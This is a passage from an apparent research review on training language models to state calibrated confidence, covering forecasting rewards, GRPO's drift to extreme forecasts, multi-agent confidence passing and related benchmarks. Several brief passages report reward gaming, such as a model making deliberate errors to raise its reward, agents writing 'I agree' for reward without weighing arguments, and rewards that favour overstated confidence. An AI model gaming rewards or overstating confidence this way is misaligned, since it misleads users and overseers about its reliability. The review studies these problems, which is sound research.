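| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53, 0.58 |
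| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.17 | |

In every row, lower stated confidence could account for most of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, stating the same confidence for every answer would have achieved about 0.13 of the 0.16 reduction in the Brier score. The OLMo-2 model did no better than constant confidence, and Qwen3-8B did worse because it was still overconfident.

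But discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, did improve, especially when the model could see a reason for doubt. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC reached 0.80 when some questions lacked the necessary paragraphs, because missing evidence is easier to notice than a misremembered fact. The Llama model's average confidence was only 9 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones before training, but 16 to 36 points higher afterwards on each of five datasets. Because this gap appeared within each dataset, it can't come only from recognising which datasets were hard.

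Which part of the response the reward trains also seems to matter. Damani and colleagues took a finished correctness-only model and applied the Brier penalty only to its discussion of doubts and its confidence. The ECE on HotpotQA was fairly good at 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, so the model had learned little more than to state lower numbers. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. Joint training isn't always necessary, since Bani-Harouni and colleagues held the answers fixed and the AUROC still rose to 0.859. Their model had not gone through correctness-only RL for reasoning, which favours the first explanation.

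The confidences from RLCR were informative enough to improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that weighting each answer by its stated confidence picked the right one more often than a simple majority vote did.

On unfamiliar questions, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model clearly beat stating the same confidence every time only on TriviaQA, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.24. On CommonsenseQA it scored 0.17, while stating 91% every time would have scored 0.08. The comparison is demanding because the constant confidence matches the model's accuracy, which isn't known in advance for a new kind of question. A developer who can measure that accuracy on a sample of the new questions could correct the overall level of the percentages, and the model's better ranking of its answers would then be more useful.

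## Does training on real outcomes correct forecasts and numerical estimates?

Reinforcement learning on the results of real events makes language models' forecasts better calibrated. In three studies of yes/no questions, training with the usual scoring rules cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about a third to two-thirds. There is much less evidence on numerical quantities. An agent trained to predict its own success mostly learned to state lower percentages and to recognise hard tasks.

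### When the probability is the answer

A forecast of a yes/no event consists only of a probability. A 5% forecast is as confident as a 95% one, because it implies a 95% chance that the event won't happen. Overconfident forecasts are therefore too close to 0% or 100%.

In the guessing game, the model trained with the logarithmic score raised its reward by making deliberate errors. A forecaster can't do this because nothing it writes changes the outcome, so the logarithmic score is safer for forecasts than for answers.

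Outcomes can take months to arrive, so researchers train models on past events and show them only news from before a chosen date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe two ways this can fail. The supplied material may contain later information, or the model's pretraining text may include the outcome. Either would make the model's forecasts look better on past events than they would on future ones.

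### What one outcome can teach

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of a question asked on 12 December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. The answer was yes, but that doesn't make 100% the right forecast for December.

Suppose the fair probability of an event was 70%. In seven out of ten such cases the event happens, and a forecast of 95% gets a better reward than a forecast of 70%, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against 0.09. In the other three, the 95% forecast scores 0.90 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. The 70% forecast has the better average, 0.21 against 0.27, but this advantage only emerges over many comparable events. Some kinds of event, such as presidential elections, are too rare for that.

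Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, can also serve as training targets. If the fair probability is 70%, a single outcome is typically about 46 percentage points away from it, so a price that is 10 points off is a much better guide. Averaging about 21 similar outcomes would be as accurate as that price, and averaging more would be more accurate. Lee and colleagues therefore favour market prices for rare kinds of event and outcomes for common ones. A model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market.

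Market prices and actual outcomes can also be combined. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system that counted a forecast as correct if it fell between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the actual outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% were correct.

### A small model trained on market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. A second set of runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

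When a response contained no readable probability, the researchers gave it a reward of −1 in training, the same as for a completely certain forecast that proved wrong. In testing, they gave it a Brier score of 0.25, which is what a forecast of 50% always gets. The harsher rule matters in training because a badly overconfident model can average worse than 0.25. If unreadable responses scored 0.25 in training too, that model could improve its reward by giving no forecast.

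The test used 1,265 questions with forecast dates after every training question had been settled. Both trained models in the table were trained on the larger training set, one with ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward, and the other with a modified GRPO, which leaves out the usual division by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
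| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models had a lower ECE than o1, a much larger reasoning model from 2024. The ReMax model was also more accurate than o1, but it had the advantage of combining seven forecasts, which averages out some random error. The difference in Brier score between modified GRPO and o1 could be due to chance. The market clearly outperformed every model.

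The forecasts still contained some information that the prices lacked. In a simulation that placed one small bet on every question, the ReMax model made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was highly confident, the model's bets against it did no better than chance.

### Generated questions and Metaculus

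In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) replaced market questions with 5,120 questions generated from news articles. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes from later news. It was not given the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise to the training without favouring any particular style of forecast.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score and limited its forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the penalty for a confident error. They tested it on another 500 generated questions and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

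| Model | Generated: Brier score | ECE | Metaculus: Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The trained model beat an untrained model with seven times as many parameters. The improvement on Metaculus is the stronger evidence, because those questions came from a different source than the training data. Taking the median of seven forecasts from an untrained model did not lower the expected calibration error, which suggests the original errors were systematic rather than random.

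Before training, however, Qwen3-32B did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. A model that already forecasts well may not improve as much.

### Does the choice of scoring rule matter?

Proper scoring rules all favour honest forecasts, but the logarithmic score discourages near-certain forecasts much more strongly than the Brier score does. If a model lowers a forecast from 5% to 1% and the event then happens, its Brier score worsens only from 0.90 to 0.98, while its logarithmic penalty rises from 3.0 to 4.6.

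To test whether such differences matter, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different scoring rules. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and kept the other settings the same. Two of the rules were Beta(2,8), which puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which puts most weight on errors near 50%.

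| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, but only slightly (0.1648 against 0.1653), and the log-trained model had the lowest ECE. When the researchers repeated the training three times with each of these two rewards, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the same average AUROC. They were still better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst of them was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model.

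The weak result for Beta(8,8) is consistent with its design, since this rule gives little reward for precision in forecasts well below 50%. Many good forecasts were in that range because only 28.5% of the test events happened.

All five rewards improved calibration much more than discrimination. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each improvement in Brier score into three parts: a better average probability, more information about which events would happen, and less random variation. The better average probability accounted for more than half of the estimated improvement with every reward. After training, the models gave low probabilities more often, which suits a set of questions where most answers are no.

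Learning the base rate can't explain all of the improvement, because stating 28.5% on every question would have scored 0.204, worse than even the untrained model. But a model that has learned how often one set of events happens may need correcting again when the mix of questions changes.

### Why forecasts drift towards 0% and 100%

Some models' forecasts become more extreme as training continues, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. One cause is that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

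Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of the forecasts in a group are 80% while the other half are 90%. The 90% forecasts' Brier score will be 0.03 better than the others' if the event happens and 0.17 worse if it doesn't. Their average advantage is 0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.17, or −0.01, so training should favour 80%.

Dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into 2. The 90% forecasts then gain 2 in four cases out of five and lose 2 in the fifth, for an average gain of 1.2. Training therefore favours 90%, and by the same calculation it then favours anything higher. This happens because the division makes the large penalty for a rare confident mistake, which should discourage overconfidence, the same size as the small reward for being right.

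*Uncalibrated Reasoning* found this effect in a language model as well as in the artificial experiment with random outcomes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. Its ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Its yes/no accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

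In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study, a model trained with ordinary GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. When training left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%. Some of the ordinary GRPO model's extreme forecasts were plainly too extreme, though such forecasts can be right. For example, when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model described the chance as "almost zero" but gave a forecast of exactly 0.

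Removing the division also made the model sometimes mix Chinese with English or write gibberish. The researchers added penalties for both, and for missing explanations. With these penalties, a model trained on the larger set gave extreme forecasts 13.1% of the time and wrote less gibberish.

Repeated training on the same events can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, because those forecasts score best once a model has memorised the outcomes. Lee and colleagues warn that this may happen after enough passes through the data, and suggest stopping early. The model in the 2025 study saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. Repetition therefore can't have caused the 39.3% of its forecasts that were extreme.

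### Forecasting the same event on several dates

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search news articles for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates before it was settled. The 1,028 training events provided 3,965 forecasting tasks. Forecasting an event repeatedly lets the model learn from the same outcome with different amounts of evidence, though it doesn't add independent outcomes.

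The tests included questions with more than two options, so the researchers summed the squared errors over all options. These scores can't be compared with the Brier scores above.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo (230 events) | FutureX (343 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
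| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

Better use of evidence mattered more than better searching. The trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one when both read the same articles. Switching a given model from the untrained agent's articles to the trained agent's improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so training also taught it a more suitable default level of confidence.

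Ye and colleagues also tested GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation. They show mathematically that when a question has several options, the division can make forecasts too extreme, too even, or tilted towards the wrong option. In their runs, it made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the top choice was correct.

### Confidence in a numerical estimate

For a quantity such as the carbohydrate in a meal, an estimate can be nearly right. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, used this in a method called CARE-PPO, which pays more for smaller errors. One version of the reward is

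reward = 8 × exp(−error² ÷ 200)

An exact estimate of carbohydrate earns 8, an error of 7.5 grams earns about 6, and an error of 30 grams earns almost nothing.

The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second model called the critic, which learns to predict the reward a response will earn. Developers normally discard the critic after training, but Dhaliwal and colleagues kept it and used its prediction, divided by 8, as the confidence in each estimate. The model that writes the estimate therefore doesn't have to state any confidence.

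Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained to estimate the carbohydrate content of meals and the prices of products from their descriptions. The table gives the average error of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Carbohydrate | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 g | $18.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.5 g | $11.59 |
| RL, 1 for a close estimate and 0 otherwise | 12.4 g | $15.03 |
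| CARE-PPO, formula above | 10.4 g | $13.57 |
| CARE-PPO, reward falls in proportion to error | 11.4 g | $12.69 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the most accurate estimates, but its confidence measures did not identify the inaccurate ones well. The critic did this better than written percentages or token probabilities. The researchers measured this ability by removing the least confident estimates first and checking how quickly the average error of the rest fell. The critic kept its advantage on meals described in five other languages and on electronics, although the price model had trained only on appliances. Even the critic trained with the 1-or-0 reward ranked estimates better than the written percentages did.

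This test measures discrimination, not calibration. A critic's score of 0.75 has no single meaning as a probability, since it could mean that the estimate is certain to be about 7.5 grams off, or that it has a 75% chance of being exact and a 25% chance of being useless. Someone choosing an insulin dose would need to know which. The model's text never includes the score, so that person sees it only if the developer passes it on.

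### Ranges remain almost untested

A range would distinguish the two cases, and untrained models usually give ranges that are too narrow. But no published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to reward a language model for the ranges it gives.

The closest work trains the spread of repeated estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026), the model makes 12 estimates of the same quantity, and the researchers score them as a group:

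group score = −(average distance from the true value) + ½ × (average distance between estimates)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second stops the estimates from bunching together when the model has reason to be unsure. The averages in the second term include each estimate's zero distance from itself. Each estimate's reward is how much it improves the group's score.

Suppose the true value is 5 and three estimates are 3, 4 and 8. The group's score is −0.89. Removing the 8 would lower the score to −1.25, so the reward for the 8 is 0.36. Removing the 3 would lower it to −1.00, so the reward for the 3 is only 0.11. The 8 gets the larger reward, despite being further from the true value, because it is the only estimate that is too high. If the reward were based on each estimate's squared error, the 8 would get the lowest reward of the three.

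Park and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, the speed and memory use of computer programs, and the properties of molecules. They report that its spreads were better calibrated than those from supervised fine-tuning or a squared-error reward, and that its estimates were at least as accurate in most tests. A user could turn repeated estimates into a range by leaving out the highest and lowest few, but would have to query the model many times.

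*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) rewards ranges directly, but in a model that analyses data tables. Its reward combines coverage with width, as the interval score does. The interval score would therefore be an obvious reward to try for ranges that language models write.

### Teaching an agent to predict its own success

An agent's forecast about its own task differs from a forecast about the news because the agent's later actions affect the outcome. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

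The agent made six attempts at each task. The success or failure of an attempt became the label for every step in it, and a Brier-based reward scored each stated confidence against that label. The agent also received a reward for success, which discourages it from failing on purpose to make a pessimistic forecast come true. Its success rate stayed at about 20%.

Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. The last column of the table shows what the agent would have scored by always stating the observed success rate.

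| | Untrained | After training | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 | 0 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 | 0.161 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 | 0.500 |

Most of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from lower average confidence, which fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. That share is below the 20% success rate because failed attempts take more steps. The higher AUROC shows that the agent also became somewhat better at telling early on which attempts would succeed. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

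Two of the four rewards included a bonus for staying near 50%, to stop the confidences from collapsing to 0% or 100%. The bonus also distorts them. With the plain Brier version, a model earns the most reward by stating about 14% confidence in an attempt that is certain to fail. This distortion probably explains part of the remaining error.

Training mainly improved the agent's predictions of which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, training had not clearly improved how well the agent's confidence separated successes from failures. The trained confidence could therefore help a system choose which tasks to give to a person, but not which of several attempts at one task to abandon.

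In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training helped separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The AUROC for this comparison rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

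## Can the partner's success or failure serve as the reward?

In May 2026, Deshpande and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to give Codenames clues, with a reward that depended on which words a partner picked. Such a reward can make a model more useful to its partner, but it trains the model to give whichever number leads to the highest reward, and that number may still be too high. The evidence of better calibration comes from methods that also score the partner's or the model's own confidence against the facts.

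### Clues rewarded by a partner's guesses

The models had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On each board, the model saw two to six target words and two to six other words, wrote a clue, and listed the targets it meant the clue to cover. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed, then saw the clue and the shuffled board. It could guess at most as many words as the model had listed. With *T* target words and *N* other words, the reward was

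reward = (targets guessed ÷ *T*) − (other words guessed ÷ *N*) − (share of guesses not on the board)

One more guess adds 1 ÷ *T* if it hits a target and subtracts 1 ÷ *N* if it hits another word on the board. If the guess has probability *p* of being right, the average change is *p* ÷ *T* − (1 − *p*) ÷ *N*. This is positive when *p* is above *T* ÷ (*T* + *N*).

On a board with two targets and six other words, a hit adds 0.50 to the reward and a miss subtracts 0.17, so a further guess raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. With six targets and two other words, a hit adds 0.17 and a miss subtracts 0.50, so the threshold is 75%. The threshold always equals the share of targets on the full board, so a random first guess has an expected reward of zero.

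The number with the highest average reward can therefore be an overstatement. Suppose that on the board with two targets, the partner has a 90% chance of getting the first pick right and a 30% chance of getting the second right. A clue for one word earns an average reward of 0.43, and a clue for two words earns 0.47. The reward favours "two", although the partner will find only 1.2 words on average. On the board with six targets, the same reward encourages caution, because even a second guess with a 70% chance of success lowers the average reward.

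The formula doesn't compare the promised number with the result. On a board with six words of each kind, a model that lists six targets earns 4/6 − 2/6, or 0.33, if the partner finds four of them and picks two wrong words. A model that lists two targets earns the same score if the partner finds both. The scoring is also more forgiving than the ordinary game, where a wrong pick ends the turn. Here the partner's whole list counts, so later hits can make up for an early miss.

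When the partner is cautious, overstatement doesn't lower the reward at all. The guessing prompt allows fewer guesses than the maximum, so if the model lists six targets and the partner makes only two guesses, both right, the reward is again 0.33.

Deshpande and colleagues also trained the same models as guessers, using ready-made clues and the same reward. In those examples, the maximum number of guesses never exceeded the number of words that fitted the clue, so the guessers had no practice in discounting an inflated number.

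The paper's main results concern creativity and reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts, while the two smaller models gained more on mathematics and science questions. These results are not evidence that training raises or lowers overconfidence. Testing for that would mean comparing the number of targets a model lists with the number its partner finds, before and after training, and the paper reports no such comparison.

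### Hints rewarded by corrected answers

*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) measures the partner's success more directly. In its system, TalkMesh, several copies of a small model answer the same question. The most confident copy writes a short hint, and copies with less than 50% confidence revise their answers after reading it. A revision scores +1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The hint's reward is the average of these scores, so a hint that corrects two of four answers and spoils one gets a reward of 0.25.

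This reward penalizes a wrong hint only when it changes a listener's right answer to a wrong one. TalkMesh picks listeners for their low confidence, so many of them will already be wrong. With those listeners, a confident wrong hint receives no larger penalty than a wrong hint that expresses doubt.

The training made hints more useful. With 32 copies of SmolLM3-3B, accuracy on competition mathematics was 59.0% without hints, 66.0% with hints from the untrained model and 72.2% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 41.7%, 45.0% and 46.3%. However, the partner's success affected only the text of the hints, because the confidence figures came from a separate component that Turkcan trained by supervised learning on solutions marked right or wrong.

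### Scoring what a reader comes to believe

Two studies from 2024 made the partner's confidence part of the reward. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, so their results are out of date, but their methods are still instructive.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, started from the fact that a paragraph contains many claims, so one percentage at the end can't describe them all. They scored the paragraph by what a reader could predict after reading it. Training with this reward worked as follows:

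1. The researchers turned a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model, Llama 2 7B, wrote the paragraph, with phrases such as "I estimate a 75% chance" where it was unsure.
3. A simulated reader, built from two fine-tuned language models, listed the possible answers in the paragraph and gave each a probability.
4. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, with a penalty if the probabilities did not add up to 100%.

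In one test, the model had to say what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (the silencer). A version trained with RL for factual accuracy alone named the Maxim machine gun and expressed no doubt. The version trained with the simulated reader gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. If a reader adopts those figures, the reward is ln 0.25, or −1.39. If the reader had instead given the silencer only 1% after reading the text, the reward would have been ln 0.01, or −4.61.

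Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to express doubt. They sampled several paragraphs on each subject and had a larger language model merge them into one, which stated a confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the readers' forecasts.

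| Questions and reader | RL for accuracy only | After the supervised step | After RL with the simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Science exams, simulated reader | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedicine, simulated reader | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |

The supervised model already had a much lower ECE than the one trained for accuracy. Reinforcement learning then cut the remaining ECE by about a third on trivia and science questions and by an eighth on biomedical ones. Part of this reduction came from better answers. On trivia with the simulated reader, accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points between the last two columns, which could account for most of the 0.058 fall in ECE. On the science questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points while ECE fell by 0.100, so the readers' confidence there must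 have become more realistic.

The logarithmic score applies here to the reader's forecast, so it favours honest text only if the reader takes the text at face value. If a reader treated every stated 80% as 60%, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by writing 80%. The human readers' results were close to those of the simulated reader, which suggests that people read the percentages much as intended. Band and colleagues caution that interpretations may differ more for vaguer phrases.

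### Training on whether a listener accepts an answer

Many partners simply accept an answer or reject it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on that decision. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and showed them to a second language model acting as a listener. They removed the answer itself from each response, so that the listener had to judge by the wording. They then ranked the possible results:

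- A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that the listener rejects are equally good.
- A right answer that the listener rejects is worse.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepts is worst.

A reward for acceptance alone would teach a model to sound certain about everything. The ranking avoids this because it also depends on correctness, and it favors caution. LACIE uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses instead of scoring new ones during training. LACIE is therefore related to the other methods here but is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

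The researchers measured how confident an answer sounded by the listener's probability of accepting it. Averaged over three base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, LACIE training raised the AUROC of this measure by 20.7 points and lowered its ECE by 7.8 points. Training on correctness alone, without the listener, gave an AUROC 13.3 points lower than LACIE's. But after LACIE training, Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from about 1%, and its recall, the share of right answers that the listener accepted, fell from 76% to 55%.

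Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B to questions they could not answer themselves. They accepted 32 of 42 incorrect answers before the model's training and 17 of 41 afterwards. Their acceptance of correct answers barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37, so they did not simply become more suspicious. The study is small, but it tests whether the wording helps a person decide, which is what matters to a partner.

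The model also learned to sound more authoritative. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that people may find such a model annoying. They also warn that their ranking may not suit every user, since some would rather risk accepting a wrong answer than miss a right one.

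### Passing a confidence figure between agents

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MASCAL, the fullest test with AI agents. MASCAL trains an upstream agent to attach a probability to its answer and a downstream agent to act on that probability. All the agents in the main tests started as Qwen3-8B.

Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. In sequential handoff, the upstream agent searches once to identify the director and sends a report. The downstream agent can then search twice more to find the birthplace or check the director's name. In report fusion, two upstream agents each report on the same first step. In answer review, which involves no searches, one agent solves a whole logic or mathematics problem and the other checks the solution.

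Each agent writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong. MASCAL calculates the confidence from the model's internal scores for two special tokens that mean "high" and "low":

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(low score − high score))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for "high" gives 88%. The model never has to write the percentage as digits. Training uses a separate signal for each part of the response:

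- The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The analysis earns 1 − (confidence − correctness)², the same squared error that Damani and colleagues used in RLCR. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns 0.19, and one with 30% confidence earns 0.91.
- A supervised calibration loss adjusts the confidence directly. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the same two wrong answers have losses of 2.30 and 0.36.

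In MASCAL, Fan and colleagues first train the upstream agent with a reward that depends only on its own answers, not on its partner's success. This stage makes the number it reports accurate. They then freeze that agent and use its reports to train the downstream agent, which is rewarded for the final answer and so has a reason to use the number.

Getting an agent to use another's confidence is difficult in itself. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trained debating agents on a mixture of correctness and confidence rewards, and the agents stopped responding to each other and wrote only a final answer. The paper added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", but an agent could earn it by writing those words without weighing anyone's argument.

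MASCAL instead measures how much each token the downstream agent wrote depends on the upstream confidence. It hides the confidence figure and recalculates each token's probability. The tokens whose probabilities change most then count for more in the update, whether the final answer earned a good or a bad reward. In handoff, this weighting raised accuracy from 55.45% to 59.00%.

### What MASCAL improved

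The table compares MASCAL with the same arrangements trained by correctness-only RL, in which the agents pass no confidence. The Brier scores are for the final answer. The last column shows the Brier score MASCAL would have received if it had stated its accuracy on each test set as its confidence in every answer.

| Arrangement | Accuracy, correctness-only RL | Accuracy, MASCAL | Brier score, correctness-only RL | Brier score, MASCAL | Brier score at constant confidence |
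|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 47.49% | 59.00% | 0.4498 | 0.1947 | 0.24 |
| Fusion | 54.78% | 61.45% | 0.3965 | 0.1940 | 0.23 |
| Review, logic | 73.85% | 76.59% | 0.2266 | 0.1489 | 0.17 |
| Review, mathematics | 72.91% | 78.69% | 0.2608 | 0.0816 | 0.15 |

MASCAL scored better than constant confidence in every arrangement, so its confidence numbers helped separate right answers from wrong ones. In handoff, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82. But the correctness-only system could have lowered its Brier score in handoff from 0.45 to about 0.25 just by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time, so most of the improvement there could have come from a more realistic overall level of confidence.

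The gain in accuracy is notable because the handoff lowered accuracy when the answer came without a confidence figure. A single agent trained by correctness-only RL answered 50.47% of the same questions correctly, 3 percentage points more than the pair, whose downstream agent had no indication of how far to trust the answer it received.

Fan and colleagues also tested MAGRPO and MHGPO, two methods that train several agents together for the team's result. In handoff, these reached 48.87% and 49.29%, barely better than training the agents on correctness one at a time. On logic problems, both did worse than that simpler training. The researchers did not report the calibration of these two systems' final answers, so they did not test whether a shared reward for success alone would teach an upstream agent to give honest numbers.

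### Does the downstream agent use the number?

To find out, Fan and colleagues changed only the upstream confidence in finished reports. In one test they marked it as unavailable, and in another they replaced it with a random value.

| Upstream confidence | Handoff | Fusion | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.00% | 61.45% | 76.59% | 78.69% |
| Hidden | 50.00% | 54.98% | 76.28% | 77.42% |
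| Random | 49.32% | 54.80% | 73.86% | 73.07% |

The agent clearly responds to the upstream confidence figure. In mathematics, hiding the figure lowered accuracy only slightly, since a reviewer can check the solution itself, but random figures cut accuracy by more than five points. They must have led the reviewer to change correct solutions or keep wrong ones. Consistent with this, when the upstream confidence was low, the agent searched more and, in answer review, revised the answer more often.

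The large drop in handoff when the confidence figure was hidden is harder to interpret, because the downstream agent had trained only on reports that contained one. A report without the figure was unfamiliar as well as less informative. Training another downstream agent on the same reports with the figure removed would give a fairer comparison.

Random figures also differ from inflated ones, which are consistently too high. For an answer with an even chance of being right, a random figure is as likely to be too low as too high. Adding 20 points to every upstream figure would show how much overstatement harms performance, and whether the downstream agent learns to subtract the excess with further training. Fan and colleagues did not run this test.

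### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

Fan and colleagues removed one part of the downstream agent's training at a time. Each cell gives accuracy and the Brier score of the final answer.

| Training | Handoff | Fusion | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASCAL | 59.00%, 0.195 | 61.45%, 0.194 | 76.59%, 0.149 | 78.69%, 0.082 |
| Without the confidence reward | 57.55%, 0.210 | 54.46%, 0.231 | 74.01%, 0.154 | 78.08%, 0.089 |
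| Without the calibration loss | 52.37%, 0.309 | 51.81%, 0.442 | 74.47%, 0.241 | 78.05%, 0.093 |
| Written confidence | 49.97%, 0.302 | 56.30%, 0.320 | 73.86%, 0.250 | 77.42%, 0.117 |

The calibration loss improved the Brier score far more than the confidence reward did in every arrangement except mathematics, where both effects were small. Since that loss is supervised, reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain MASCAL's calibration. The confidence reward mattered more for accuracy in fusion, where accuracy fell seven points without it.

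Without the calibration loss, fusion fell to 51.81%, below the 54.78% of the system that passed no confidence. Fan and colleagues removed the loss only from the downstream agent's training, after the upstream agents had already learned calibrated confidence. The result shows that poor training of the receiving agent can waste a good signal, but it doesn't quite establish their conclusion that an uncalibrated signal can mislead an agent more than having no signal.

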